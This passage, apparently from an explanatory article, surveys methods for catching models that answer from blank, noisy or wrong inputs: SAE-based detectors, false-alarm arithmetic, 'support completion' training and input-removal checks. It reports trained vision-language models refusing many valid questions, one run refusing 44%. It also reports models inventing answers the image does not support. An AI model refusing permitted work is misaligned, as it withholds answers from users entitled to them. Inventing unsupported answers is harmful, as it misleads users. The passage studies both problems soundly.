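The first term is the SAE's error in rebuilding the vector **x**, divided by the median error *s* on its training data, so it equals 1 for a typical vector. In the second term, *z*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and *p*ᵢ is the share of training examples that activate it. With natural logarithms, a feature active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6. A feature active half the time has a weight of zero, and features active more often than that lower the score.

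These weights follow from a simple model. If features were independent, the improbability of a particular pattern of active features would be

$$-\log P=\text{constant}+\sum_{\text{active }i}\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

The energy score multiplies each of these weights by the feature's strength. Because the model treats features as independent, it can miss an input that combines common features in an unusual way, as shuffled text might.

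The average score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos. The first term of the score, the reconstruction error, is about 1 for a typical vector, so nearly all of the score must come from the second term unless a few vectors have enormous errors. Suresh and colleagues intended the two terms to be on a similar scale, but the reconstruction error seems to have little influence.

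The researchers compared the energy score with two older measures. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the training average, relative to the normal spread in each direction. The energy score had almost no correlation with either (below 0.09 in absolute value), so it measures something different, though not necessarily something better. In their main test of its usefulness, the researchers used it to choose fine-tuning examples rather than to detect meaningless inputs, and models trained on those examples handled typos slightly better.

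For images, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained SAEs on several layers of two ImageNet classifiers. For every category, they stored the average pattern of active features. When a new image arrives, the classifier predicts a category and the detector compares the image's pattern **z** with the stored average **μ** for that category:

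$$S=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\frac{\mathbf{z}_\ell\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell}{\|\mathbf{z}_\ell\|\,\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell\|}.$$

This is the average cosine similarity over the chosen layers *L*. A low value means the image activates different features than images in its predicted category normally do. For example, if an image of static is labelled "dishrag", the detector checks whether its activations in the earlier layers also resemble those of a dishrag.

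On a vision transformer, the SAE method had an average AUC of 0.924 across sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven older methods. Another of the seven, an unrelated score also called energy, uses only the classifier's final outputs and averaged 0.708. It was near chance at telling handwritten digits from ImageNet photographs (0.527), while the SAE method scored 0.986. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, the SAE method's lead shrank to 0.896 against 0.893.

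The advantage on the transformer came partly from the earlier layers, which separated textures and damaged photographs better than the last layer did. Static differs from photographs mainly in its fine grain, so early layers should probably help there too, but Karmacharya and colleagues don't include static among their test sets for unfamiliar content.

Detecting static may not require a network. A program can recognise independent random pixels because neighbouring ones are uncorrelated, and a blank image because every pixel is the same. Software can also count attachments before it sends a question to a model. Learned detectors are more useful for inputs that pass these checks but still can't support an answer.

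### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can look accurate in tests and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of inputs are meaningless, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of ordinary inputs. The probability that a flagged input is meaningless is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.95}{0.01\times0.95+0.99\times0.05}\approx16\%.$$

Out of 10,000 inputs, the detector flags 95 of the 100 meaningless ones and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. If the system refused every flagged input, it would refuse about five ordinary inputs for each meaningless one. For half the flagged inputs to be meaningless, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

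These assumptions are generous. When Karmacharya and colleagues set their detector on the vision transformer to flag 5% of ordinary images, it caught an average of 74% of unfamiliar ones. It caught more than 96% of handwritten digits but only 16% of images in the hardest set.

Whether 16% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if the system only asks the user to confirm that the right file is attached, which takes a few seconds, but much more if it withholds the answer. Only five of the 9,410 inputs that pass are meaningless, though nearly all inputs were ordinary before the detector screened them.

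### Training on blank and wrong images

Developers can also teach the model itself to decline. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* traces mirage responses to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Every training example pairs a question with a matching image, so the loss never penalizes the model for how it responds to a blank or wrong image.

The usual loss also gives only a weak reason to look at the image when the question already suggests the answer. A model that ignores images but otherwise predicts as well as possible has an extra loss of

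$$H(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-H(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, image}),$$

where *H* is the uncertainty that remains. If the answer to some kind of question is "no" 90% of the time, and the image always settles it, the extra loss is 0.33 nats. It would be 0.69 if both answers were equally common. On questions whose wording gives the answer away completely, ignoring the image costs nothing.

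The researchers propose "support completion", which adds the missing kinds of input to the training data. Each question appears four times: with its own image, with a black image, with a wrong image from the same field, and with a wrong image from another field. For a question about a chest X-ray, the wrong images might be another patient's X-ray and a scanned document. The model learns to answer in the first case and to decline in the other three. In the full method, an earlier stage also trains the model to match questions with their images.

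The 15 training runs covered ten models. Before training, the models answered 45–88% of questions paired with a blank or wrong image as if the image supported the question. After training, they did so for 3–18%. The table shows the average of four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image | What the rate counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Unsupported answers | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Unsupported answers | 23.7% | 3.5% |
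| Wrong, from the same field | Unsupported answers | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Training nearly eliminated mirage responses to black images, but about two-thirds of the mirage responses to plausible wrong images remained. A model can recognise a black image without considering the question, but to reject another patient's X-ray, it has to detect that the image doesn't show what the question is about. People also found these cases hard, and two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to wrong images from the same field, compared with 13 of 140 for black images.

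False refusals varied widely between runs, from 3.5% to 25.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One InternVL3-8B run reached the lowest rate of unsupported answers, 2.9%, by refusing 44% of questions with valid images. If 1% of images were black and the rest valid, only about 6% of refusals would be correct for a model with the average rates in the table.

The researchers could reduce false refusals after training by making the refusal token less likely. In one run, this lowered them from 29% to 10% but raised unsupported answers from 6% to 10%. A developer can therefore choose a balance to suit the use, such as more refusals in a hospital and fewer in a photo-search app.

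To find out which examples mattered, they retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different subsets, this time without the matching stage. The table shows the rates of unsupported answers, with the rates of false refusals in the last column.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong, same field | Wrong, other field | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
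| Correct and black images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Correct and both kinds of wrong image | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |

Training only on correct images made the problem much worse, which supports the explanation based on the loss. Adding black images fixed the response to black images and almost nothing else. Similarly, when Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to be unsure about noise, one of their networks stayed just as confident on unfamiliar photographs. A model's success on static or blank images is therefore weak evidence that it will respond well to a plausible but wrong image.

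The table also shows that the model needs training examples in which the image is the reason to decline, because learning to refuse unanswerable questions isn't enough.

Training on correct images alone raised accuracy on valid images from 49% to 56%, while training on all four kinds raised it only to 52%. Teaching the model to decline therefore lost part of the improvement that the same questions and answers could have provided. Comparing accuracy only with the original model hides this loss.

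Training was better in only some respects than placing an existing detector in front of the original model. In one comparison, a detector based on SigLIP, a network that matches images with text, left the same 6% of unsupported answers as training did and refused slightly fewer valid questions. But the trained model answered 45% of valid questions correctly, compared with 38% for the original model with the detector, which can block answers but not improve them.

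The method also worked on fields left out of training and on MMStar, a separate benchmark, where unsupported answers fell from 38% to 5%. But all the blank images were black, so these tests don't show how the models would respond to static. The automatic judge tended to overcount unsupported responses, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

### Removing the input to check an answer

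A user can't usually inspect a model's activations, but can ask the same question again with the input removed or replaced by noise. If the answer doesn't change, the user has reason to distrust it. For example, if a model gives the same licence-plate number for a photograph and for an image of static, the number almost certainly didn't come from the photograph.

The test works best when the answer would be hard to guess. Suppose 80% of scans are normal, and a model reads every scan correctly but answers "normal" when it has no image. Removing the image will leave its answer unchanged for 80% of the scans, even though it used the image every time. With a yes-or-no question, it helps to ask for a detail the user can check, such as where the evidence is in the image.

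A changed answer doesn't prove that the model used the input, because invented answers vary too. It helps to ask several times with the input and several times without it, then compare how often each answer appears.

Removing the input can also change how the model approaches the question. A model trained to detect missing files may decline to answer when there is no image, but still make little use of an attached image. Noise has a similar weakness because it looks nothing like a real input. *Mirage Probes* discarded cases in which the model gave one answer with the image and a different invented answer without it, because it was unclear whether the image had informed the answer or merely prompted a different invention.

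A stricter version of the test uses a real input of the same kind with a different correct answer, such as another patient's X-ray. If the model describes the same fracture in both, it probably isn't using either image. If its description changes to match the new X-ray, that is much better evidence that it uses the image than a refusal to describe static.

Users can also make the input gradually less informative. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that blurring valid images raised one trained model's refusal rate from 22% to 75%. If a model's answers stay equally precise as the image becomes unreadable, the detail is probably coming from somewhere other than the image.

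The wording of every version of the test should allow the model to refuse. An instruction to answer directly raised the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of unsupported answers from 45% to 90%, but the trained model's rate only from 14% to 16%.

None of these comparisons will catch an invented detail in an answer that otherwise depends on the input. If Whisper adds a sentence to a real interview, replacing the recording with silence will change most of the transcript, and the added sentence may disappear too. Someone has to compare that sentence with the recording. They also can't show that the user supplied the right file, because a model that accurately describes the wrong patient's scan will pass.
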